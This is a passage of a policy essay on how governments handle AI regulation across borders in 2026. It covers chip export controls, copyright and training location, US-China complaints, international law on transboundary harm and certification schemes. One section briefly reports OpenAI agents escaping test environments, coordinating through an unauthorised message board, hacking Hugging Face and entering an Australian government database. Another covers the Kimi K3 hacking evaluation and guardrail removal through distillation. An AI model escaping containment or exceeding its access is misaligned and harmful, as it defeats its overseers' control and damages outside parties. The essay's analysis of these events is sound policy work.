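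The host countries did not defend being used to get around American rules. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws. A Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Malaysia was already checking whether companies had re-exported chips. Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom.

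OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). Renting access to a finished model doesn't let a company train a frontier model of its own, although American developers accuse some Chinese rivals of using such access for distillation, which means training their own models on the rented model's outputs.

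The new rule also depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Chinese developer that really became Singaporean could fall outside that test, which makes Singapore-washing more valuable at a time when Beijing has made it riskier. In *Explained*, Tatlow and Feng described the practice in November as a continuing worry for Singapore, now centred on access to chips.

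### Copyright and the location of training

Copyright law gives developers a more direct reason to train in one country rather than another, because the law that applies usually depends on where the copying happens. Training a model involves copying enormous numbers of texts and images. If that copying is lawful in Japan and unlawful in Britain, a company can reduce its legal risk by training on rented computers in Japan.

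Since 2019, Japan has had one of the world's broadest copyright exceptions for data analysis. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets companies analyze works, including commercially, as long as the use is not for enjoying the work itself and does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Owners cannot opt out simply by reserving their rights, as they can under the EU's exception for commercial data mining.

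Yet Japan has not become the centre of frontier training. Most new computing power has gone to the United States, although American copyright law is much less certain than Japan's. American developers rely on "fair use", a defence that courts apply case by case, and mistakes can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but it did not move to Japan. Power, chips and staff evidently mattered more, although a company facing a similar bill before choosing a site might decide differently.

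In a 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the British government for a broad copyright exception for AI training and linked the choice of training site to regulatory clarity. A year later it withdrew from a large data-centre project in north-eastern England. The National attributes the decision to high energy costs and concern about future copyright law, after the government said it would not allow AI companies to use copyrighted works.

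This is the best example of a copyright rule affecting where a frontier developer puts its computers, although expensive electricity alone could explain the decision. OpenAI announced an expansion of its British workforce only days later. Doing both makes sense if copyright was part of the reason, because researchers in London can train models on computers abroad. In that case, Britain would lose the data centre without gaining any control over the copying.

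*Getty Images v Stability AI* shows how much protection foreign training can give. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain, but still argued that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion was not one because its trained parameters did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only on limited trademark points, over versions of its watermark that appeared in some generated images. The following month the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question.

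Under the High Court's reasoning, a company can train a model abroad on works it could not lawfully copy in Britain and then offer the model to British customers. If Getty's second argument had succeeded, British copyright law would have worked more like a market-access rule, and the place of training would have mattered much less. The case doesn't show that Stability chose foreign computers to avoid copyright law, but the judgment would encourage a developer that wanted to do so.

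### Did safety rules drive anyone out?

| Case | Rule or pressure | What moved | What the government did | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | US limits on investment and chips | Headquarters, founders and staff | China blocked the later sale to Meta | Independent again |
| Anthropic | Dispute with the Pentagon, then the June order | Only some growth in London | The US cut off foreign access for several weeks | Still in the United States |
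| Chinese developers in South-East Asia | US chip controls | Computing | The US extended its licensing rules | Existing data centres have until February to get licences |
| OpenAI's British data centre | Expected copyright law and energy costs | A planned data centre | Britain refused the use of copyrighted works | OpenAI withdrew |

No frontier developer in these cases moved to escape a safety rule. OpenAI came closest to threatening such a move in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up its European customers, which is not regulatory arbitrage.

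This is only modest evidence that safety rules don't drive developers away, because developers have faced so few binding rules. A developer could also respond to a future rule by training its next model abroad, which would attract far less attention than moving its headquarters.

The cases are better evidence about how companies would leave and who could stop them. Computing moved most easily. Chinese developers had a strong reason to use computing abroad because they could not lawfully buy the chips at home. The Manus founders moved a whole company within months, but China still blocked its sale about four months after it was announced. The United States extended its control to data centres around the world by regulating the chips inside them.

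Both governments used these powers to keep technology from a rival. They could also use them to enforce a safety rule against a company that had left, if they had such a rule and cared enough about it. The South-East Asian governments' response also suggests that a small host country will not readily protect foreign developers if it could lose access to American chips by doing so. That gives Washington unusually strong leverage over would-be havens as long as Nvidia's competitors, especially Huawei, cannot supply those countries instead.

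## How governments complain about each other's AI risks

A government that cannot cut off a foreign developer's chips or undo its sale can still complain to the government that hosts it. Complaining costs little, and in 2026 governments did a lot of it. Their complaints come in four kinds:

- your development is reckless
- your releases are unsafe
- you are denying us access
- your talk of safety is a way to hold us back

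Governments rarely accuse a named rival of reckless development. In September 2026, for example, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the UN Security Council that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He addressed this to all countries, not to Washington or Beijing in particular. Smaller powers have a reason to be tactful, because they want models and chips that only a few countries supply.

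Governments are blunter when they accuse each other of unsafe releases. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His complaint about safety was also an argument for faster development, because he concluded that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

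Complaints about access come mostly from countries that depend on foreign technology. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Europeans had a similar grievance after the US order of June 2026 cut them off from Anthropic's strongest models.

When one government doubts another's motives for warning about AI risks, their other complaints become harder to settle. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called an essay on AI safety by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "Cold War playbook". A government accused of allowing an unsafe release can respond with test results or better safeguards, but it has no similar way to prove that its own warnings are sincere.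 A rival that thinks the warnings are a pretext will discount any evidence that comes with them.

One of the US government's most persistent complaints in 2026 was that Chinese companies copy American models. This complaint does not fit any of the four categories well, because it is mainly about intellectual property. American officials sometimes presented it as a safety complaint too, which gave the Chinese government more reason to suspect their motives.

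### The exchange between the United States and China

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. He said the groups hid behind proxy accounts and tricked the models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

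He also warned that distillation can strip out a model's guardrails. But the guardrails he mentioned were meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which has little to do with hacking or loss of control. He offered to share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences, neither of which required China to act.

#### The May summit and the AI dialogue

Trump visited Beijing the following month and agreed with President Xi Jinping to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had last held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Those talks led to an agreement later that year on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

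Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that covers criminals and terrorists. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that the two countries could exchange accident reports and methods for evaluating models, but that China would not join a review system that the United States had designed alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Preventing that mistake would benefit both governments even if each cared only about its own safety.

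Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. The first session was in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed a system there for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

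Both governments endorsed the idea when Xi visited Washington later that week, but they couldn't agree on a name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese announcement used "AI" for both, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

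The same article reports that Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be more useful than an alarm, because testing can prevent an accident. Although the two countries had agreed to the channel and the next talks were due in November, public statements by the middle of that month still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on candour, but a government that sends an alert tells its main rival that one of its own best models has failed, and possibly how.

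Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump said he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As he described it, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. But it would be extremely hard to verify, and it covers how armies use AI, not how companies develop it.

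#### The July dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights, the trained parameters, by July 27. The model was cheaper than the American models, and American companies were increasingly choosing such alternatives. The day after the release, Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

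The Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which would prevent American companies from supplying a listed Chinese developer without a licence. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, however, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were copies of OpenAI's.

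Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation and objected only to covert, large-scale distillation. His distinction depends on permission and method rather than danger, so his objection would cover a harmless model copied through fake accounts but not a dangerous one that a company trained entirely from its own data.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test K3's hacking abilities and published the results on July 23. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its 10 attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

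A second test measured how far each model could get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It used 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's computer, while the strongest models reached it for about 20 of the flaws.

These results undercut the idea that K3 was unusually capable of harm, but the evaluation also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into networks. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, whereas the evaluators had switched them off to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary user in July might therefore have got more hacking help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refused.

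The results were preliminary. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company. The tests also did not examine whether Moonshot had copied Fable. Still, this was the most useful complaint of the year, because two governments published specific evidence about a foreign model, including evidence that weakened the case against it.

#### China's reply to calls for a slowdown

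Over the weekend of September 12, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called on AI companies to slow frontier development. Trump played down the calls and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". China was therefore responding to American executives whose president disagreed with them.

Along with his call, Amodei had demanded continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, but also that any global slowdown would need China's cooperation. On Monday a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

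A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation was common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

China did acknowledge that AI is dangerous. That weekend, its minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Amodei's concern was not regime security, but the minister also wanted China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI risks, which leaves some common ground.

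In an ABC News report on China's reply, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the main obstacle to cooperation. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A slowdown with the chip controls in place would help preserve America's lead. Dropping the controls would remove much of that lead, and with it the extra time that makes a slowdown acceptable to the United States. For this reason, even officials who agreed completely about the danger could fail to reach a deal.

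### The Security Council and the Secretary-General's appeal

AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On September 23, France used its Security Council presidency to hold the Council's first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, head of the American AI platform Hugging Face, spoke at the meeting.

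The meeting followed recent accidents involving AI agents. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government database of health statistics.

France compared AI to atomic energy and wanted countries to write common rules through the UN. It argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments could not ignore the executives' warnings "because they are right". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards.

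Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected both a pause and new global governance, and instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. Fu Cong, speaking for China, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology and promoted open-source models, which Chinese companies supply. Both countries were competing for customers at the meeting, which was about safety. China was more willing to support international institutions, but neither country offered to let outsiders restrain its own developers.

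Russia also wanted each state to decide its own controls. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to impose rules on frontier AI. France's meeting was a briefing without a vote.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Four days earlier, Trump had restated his opposition to global rules. Guterres can publicise the issue but cannot compel a government to join.

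### The legal duty not to harm other countries

A country injured by another's AI accident could base its complaint on a rule from a dispute over air pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions.

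The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has since developed a broader duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Nobody had proved who laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned passing ships. In later environmental cases, the court required states to act with "due diligence", which means taking reasonable care to prevent significant harm to their neighbours, including harm by private companies.

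The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change, issued in July 2025, applied this duty to a problem with contributors and victims all over the world. The court advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate companies that emit greenhouse gases. The care a state must take depends on how foreseeable and how severe the harm is. If the same standard were applied to AI, even a small chance of an enormous loss could require strict precautions.

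A state can breach the duty by failing to take precautions, even if no one is hurt. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road beside a border river without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant damage. By analogy, a country could complain that another had let a company begin a dangerous training run without any risk assessment.

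That analogy may fail, because most of these cases concern the physical environment. UN members agreed in 2015, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The United States and Britain both said in 2021 that they did not yet see a binding due-diligence rule for cyberspace. The rule might therefore be harder to apply to the hacking of a hospital in another country than to the pollution of a river.

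Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found too little evidence that the mill had polluted it. Argentina could sample the water, but a government complaining about an AI accident may need evidence that exists only in the developer's records. The ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment helps such a government, because the court allowed more use of circumstantial evidence when another state controls the place where the proof lies.

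A claim for compensation also requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the state's failure and the damage. The strength of that link depends heavily on how the model caused harm.

| Situation | Evidence of where the model came from | Link to the host government's failure |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test and enters a foreign database | Often good, because the developer has logs | Fairly direct, if a reasonable rule would have contained it |
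| Criminals abroad download a model and use it in an attack | Poor if they have altered or hidden it | Weak, because the criminals chose to attack and might have used another model |
| A risky training run has caused no harm so far | Good if other countries know about it | No damage to compensate, only a possible failure to take care |

The Australian database case belongs in the first row. Unlike most victims of hacking, Australia knew whose agent was responsible. It would still have to show that the harm was serious and that the US government, not just OpenAI, had failed to take reasonable care. A court could draw on few binding international AI standards to judge that care.

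The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The two countries where companies build most frontier AI can therefore usually refuse to be sued. The UN General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. An opinion would not need consent from Washington or Beijing and could clarify how much care a host government owes, but it would not be binding.

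### Whether complaints change behaviour

The complaints of 2026 have produced few visible changes. American officials accused Chinese developers of improper distillation in April, July and September, so in Washington's view the practice was continuing. China complained all year about access to chips, but the United States tightened its rules in November. The incident channel is a result, but it came from negotiations in which each side wanted something, and it doesn't require either government to accept less risk.

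Moonshot's next model looks like an exception. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The release came three months after the American and British evaluators found that K3's safeguards did not prevent hacking, when the threat of sanctions was still recent. Moonshot also risked losing American customers.

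But no public evidence shows that foreign pressure caused the decision. Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. Washington mainly accused the company of copying, and removing hacking material doesn't address that accusation. The Chinese government had its own reasons to worry about powerful hacking tools that anyone in China could download. A developer may also not want criminals to use its product. Foreign pressure may have contributed, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

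The removal also reversed only about a sixth of the model's gain on a hacking test. The previous model had scored 33%, and the new one scored 90.5% before the removal and 81% after it. Moonshot then published the weights in November, which lets other people try to train the removed knowledge back in. Two weeks later, Bessent was still calling Chinese models dangerous.

#### How France stopped testing in the atmosphere

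France offers a more encouraging precedent. In 1966 it began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests three years earlier, but France had not. Winds carried some of the fallout across the South Pacific, and monitoring stations in Australia and New Zealand detected it.

Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973, relying partly on a 1928 treaty. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to take part. In June the court told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on either country while the case continued. France kept testing that summer, and in January 1974 it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

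France also faced pressure outside the court. New Zealand sent a frigate to the edge of the test area with a cabinet minister on board, Australian trade unions boycotted French ships and goods, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations. In June 1974 the new government of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. Giscard and his ministers then said publicly that the series would be the last in the atmosphere.

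France kept its promise to stop atmospheric testing. In December 1974 the ICJ held that France's public promises were legally binding and that nothing was left to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been unlawful. France attributed the change to the stage its weapons programme had reached. It must have been preparing for underground tests anyway, but its neighbours' protests had made each further atmospheric test more damaging to France, and the lawsuit gave its government a reason to promise publicly that it would stop. The protests probably ended atmospheric testing sooner, though it is impossible to say by how much.

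Much depended on the country. China had accepted neither the test-ban treaty nor the court's jurisdiction, and it kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

France's Pacific neighbours had several advantages over a country that complains about AI today. They could measure the fallout and knew where it came from. Three other nuclear powers had already stopped testing in the atmosphere, so the neighbours were asking France to do the same. Above all, France could satisfy the complaint and keep its bombs by moving its tests underground. It carried out well over a hundred underground tests in Polynesia before stopping in 1996, despite continuing protests and New Zealand's attempt to reopen the case in 1995.

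AI developers could similarly meet some demands and still have a frontier model to sell. For example, a company can remove hacking material from its training data or test its agents on computers with no internet connection. A company told to stop building frontier models would have no such alternative. That demand is closer to asking France to give up nuclear weapons, which no complaint has persuaded it to do.

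## National freedom to set AI rules, or a common minimum

New Zealand could ask France to do what other nuclear powers had already done, but a government that complains about a foreign AI developer has no such standard to cite. Supporters of a common minimum want to create one. Every participating country would enforce the same minimum safety rules on its own developers but could set stricter ones. Opponents think each country should decide for itself, at least for now.

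### The case for letting countries choose

Countries can need different rules even if they agree about the danger. Where doctors are scarce, a medical chatbot that is sometimes wrong may still save lives, because most patients would otherwise get no advice. The same chatbot could do more harm than good where patients can see a doctor the same day. A single standard for medical chatbots would be too loose for one country or too strict for the other.

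When rules differ, researchers can also compare their effects. Economists could measure the effect of Europe's carbon price because some French manufacturers paid it and similar ones did not. Nobody could make such a comparison if every country adopted the same AI rule on the same day. But researchers can learn little from different rules unless someone keeps comparable records. For example, nobody had thoroughly studied which American states' rules made self-driving tests safer.

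Early rules can also be wrong and hard to remove. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. Personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. The paper argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, securing access to information and preparing flexible legal powers. Building that capacity takes years, so the paper recommends that governments start before they know what they will need it for.

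A treaty would probably be even harder to correct than a national law, because many governments would have to agree to the change. Several 2023 proposals suggested regulating any model trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A treaty with that number in its text would by now cover many models far behind the frontier.

Winter and Bullock accept that transformative AI will need some regulation. They compare it to nuclear weapons, which nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy, and they do not defend a right to endanger other countries. But they doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would make the world safer, since authoritarian states would carry on developing it. That is a reason for countries not to act alone, but also the main reason to want a common rule.

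A strict common standard could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A fixed cost such as an audit takes up a much larger share of a small training budget than of a large one, so an established developer might support expensive tests partly because they would hurt its challengers. Mark Zuckerberg's role in drafting the White House accord suggests that national rules have the same problem.

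#### The American position and R Street's

The US government bases its argument mostly on economic growth. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should measure its independence by what it can contribute to future breakthroughs rather than by whether it builds every part of the technology at home.

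Helberg's reasons for building AI quickly do not explain why a hospital in another country should bear the loss if an American model breaks into its computers. President Trump came a little closer to the problem in his November speech rejecting global rules, when he said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

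The United States also seeks to influence how other countries govern AI. Ahead of the G20's December summit in Miami, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington planned to press the other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. If a government wants other countries to be free to choose their own rules, it should presumably let them choose a shared regulator.

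R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, published a fuller case against global control. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls a global regulator unwise and unlikely to work. He expects many countries to refuse any ban or pause while their adversaries advance. He also warns that global controls could create dangers by blocking useful inventions, limiting liberties or making countries more hostile to each other. In his view, regulators held back nuclear power and advanced aviation by stopping engineers from learning through trial and error.

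Thierer prefers constant communication between governments and developers, and "soft law" (informal norms and agreements). But he accepts that global agreements can help against some malicious uses of AI and that a few especially risky applications may need stricter treatment, so he too rejects letting each country do as it likes.

Trial and error works well when the people taking the risk also suffer from the errors. If a country tries a loose rule for self-driving cars and has more crashes, its voters can change the rule and other countries can learn from it. But a loosely regulated model could damage computers on another continent. The victims would have had no vote on the rule, and the government that made it may see little reason to change it. The argument for national freedom is therefore strongest for rules on using AI within a country and weakest for rules on training and testing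 frontier models.

### Which rules need to be common

A common minimum could leave most AI policy to national governments. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, looked at nine areas of policy and asked four questions about each:

- Does one country's failure harm people in others?
- Can developers avoid a strict country's rule by moving to a looser one?
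- Do some governments lack the skills or money to regulate alone?
- Do national systems need to work together, for example so that one country can use another's test results?

They found a strong case for international rules in five areas: oversight of compute providers, labels showing where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management procedures. The case was weaker or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution, and bias.

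Dividing AI rules between national governments and a common minimum makes sense. A biased hiring program mostly harms applicants in the country that uses it, and that country's government can ban it. An AI agent that escapes from a test can harm people anywhere, and a developer could move the test to a country without rules. Many governments also lack the staff to examine a frontier model, so they would benefit from another country's results if both countries used the same methods.

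Opponents of global regulation could accept much of this list. Winter and Bullock want governments to have better information, which shared evaluations and incident reports would provide, and Thierer wants constant communication. The main disagreement is over common rules that would let someone stop a training run or a release.

### Arbitrage, fragmentation and blocs

Differences between national rules allow regulatory arbitrage, but removing every opportunity for it also has a drawback. If each country enforces its own rules against foreign companies, developers may have to build separate products for separate markets. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Suppose one round of safety tests costs $20 million. A developer selling in ten countries would pay $20 million if all ten accepted the same tests, and $200 million if each required its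 own.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe four ways that governments could settle this trade-off:

| Outcome | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion | Arbitrage |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules or accept each other's | Slow and politically difficult |
| One country's rules spread | Companies apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere | Other countries have little say |
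| Full fragmentation | Each country insists on its own system | Separate products and slower innovation |

Companies sometimes want countries to harmonise their rules. Competition authorities made their merger review rules more alike partly because a single country could block a worldwide deal, at great expense to the companies involved. Lancieri and colleagues add that this cooperation has weakened as governments have given more weight to industrial policy and national independence. Both are even greater concerns in AI.

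Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect governments to cooperate only selectively, mostly within groups of allied countries that want to avoid the problems caused by fragmentation. Allies can also agree more easily because they have similar interests and trust each other with more information. The researchers think neither a worldwide system nor the global spread of EU rules is likely in the short to medium term.

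Blocs of this kind would reduce arbitrage between countries such as France and Canada, where there was already little, but would do less about rivalry between blocs. Harmonisation also does not necessarily make rules stricter. Lancieri and colleagues think the greatest danger is that companies will persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules.

### How countries could certify one another

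Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a common minimum with a penalty attached. Their scheme would work in five steps:

1. A group of countries founds an International AI Organization, which develops minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. It might require licences for frontier developers, for their largest models and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers.
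3. The organisation checks whether the country has the right laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips and models.
5. In a stronger version, a country must adopt these trade bans itself before the organisation will certify it.

Under the licensing system that Trager and colleagues outline, a developer would tell its national regulator about a large model, including the data and hardware it planned to use, before creating the model. This makes the system stricter than rules that apply only when a company starts selling a model.

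The organisation certifies countries rather than companies, mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector inside OpenAI or DeepSeek could learn how to build a frontier model and pass that knowledge to a rival government. Under the scheme, national regulators inspect their own companies and send the organisation only the information it needs to judge the country. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

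This arrangement relies on governments to be strict with companies they may also want to help. The organisation would therefore have to judge how well a regulator works, which is harder than reading its laws. Industry could also gain too much influence over the standards, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the paper does not necessarily reflect their employers' views.

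International trade law would probably permit the import bans. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade to protect life or essential security, as long as the restriction is not disguised favouritism. A WTO panel might ask how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed bans to pass this test.

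### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The scheme borrows from three existing systems. In each of them, an international body judges countries but leaves the punishment to others.

| System | What the international body checks | Who applies the penalty | Penalty | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | How well a country supervises its airlines | Other countries' aviation regulators | Loss of routes | A plane has to land where it does business |
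| Shipping | How well a country applies the safety conventions | Port authorities | Delays, detention or refusal of entry | Inspectors can see many of a ship's defects |
| Money laundering | A country's laws and how well they work | Banks and governments | Slower, costlier access to finance | Banks already keep records of payments |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits countries and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries against ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing US flights but could not add new ones. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law.

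The system also helps countries comply. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

Trager and colleagues point out that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers in 2019. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over those 75 years, so the fall is weak evidence of the audits' effect. Mexico's response is better evidence that the penalty works.

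**Shipping.** The International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way, and port inspections give its standards their force.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is the closest precedent for a common minimum on AI, because money and software are both easy to move and hard to see. It publishes a "grey list" and a "black list" of countries with weak controls, and banks become more cautious about doing business in those countries. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

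Nobody knows whether money laundering fell nearly as much, because criminals do not report it. A government can pass every recommended law and still catch few launderers, so the FATF also judges countries on 11 practical outcomes. A similar organisation for AI would need tests like these, such as whether a regulator had ever found a violation or delayed a model.

### How a penalty changes the choice

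Without a penalty, each country gains by leaving enforcement to the others. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that enforces the standard loses 3 units of benefit but makes all ten safer, which is worth 1 unit to each, including itself. If all ten enforce it, each receives 10 − 3 = 7. A country that drops out avoids the loss of 3 and gives up only the 1 it gained from its own enforcement, so it receives 9. Every country has the same incentive to drop out, and if they all do, each receives 0.

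Now suppose each member refuses some trade with countries outside the scheme, so an outsider loses 0.5 per member. For simplicity, the members lose nothing by refusing.

| Situation | Country enforces the standard | Country stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine others enforce it, no penalty | 7 | 9 | Stay out |
| Nine others enforce it, with the penalty | 7 | 4.5 | Enforce |
| Three others enforce it, with the penalty | 1 | 1.5 | Stay out |
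| Nine others enforce it, but this country loses only 0.1 per member | 7 | 8.1 | Stay out |

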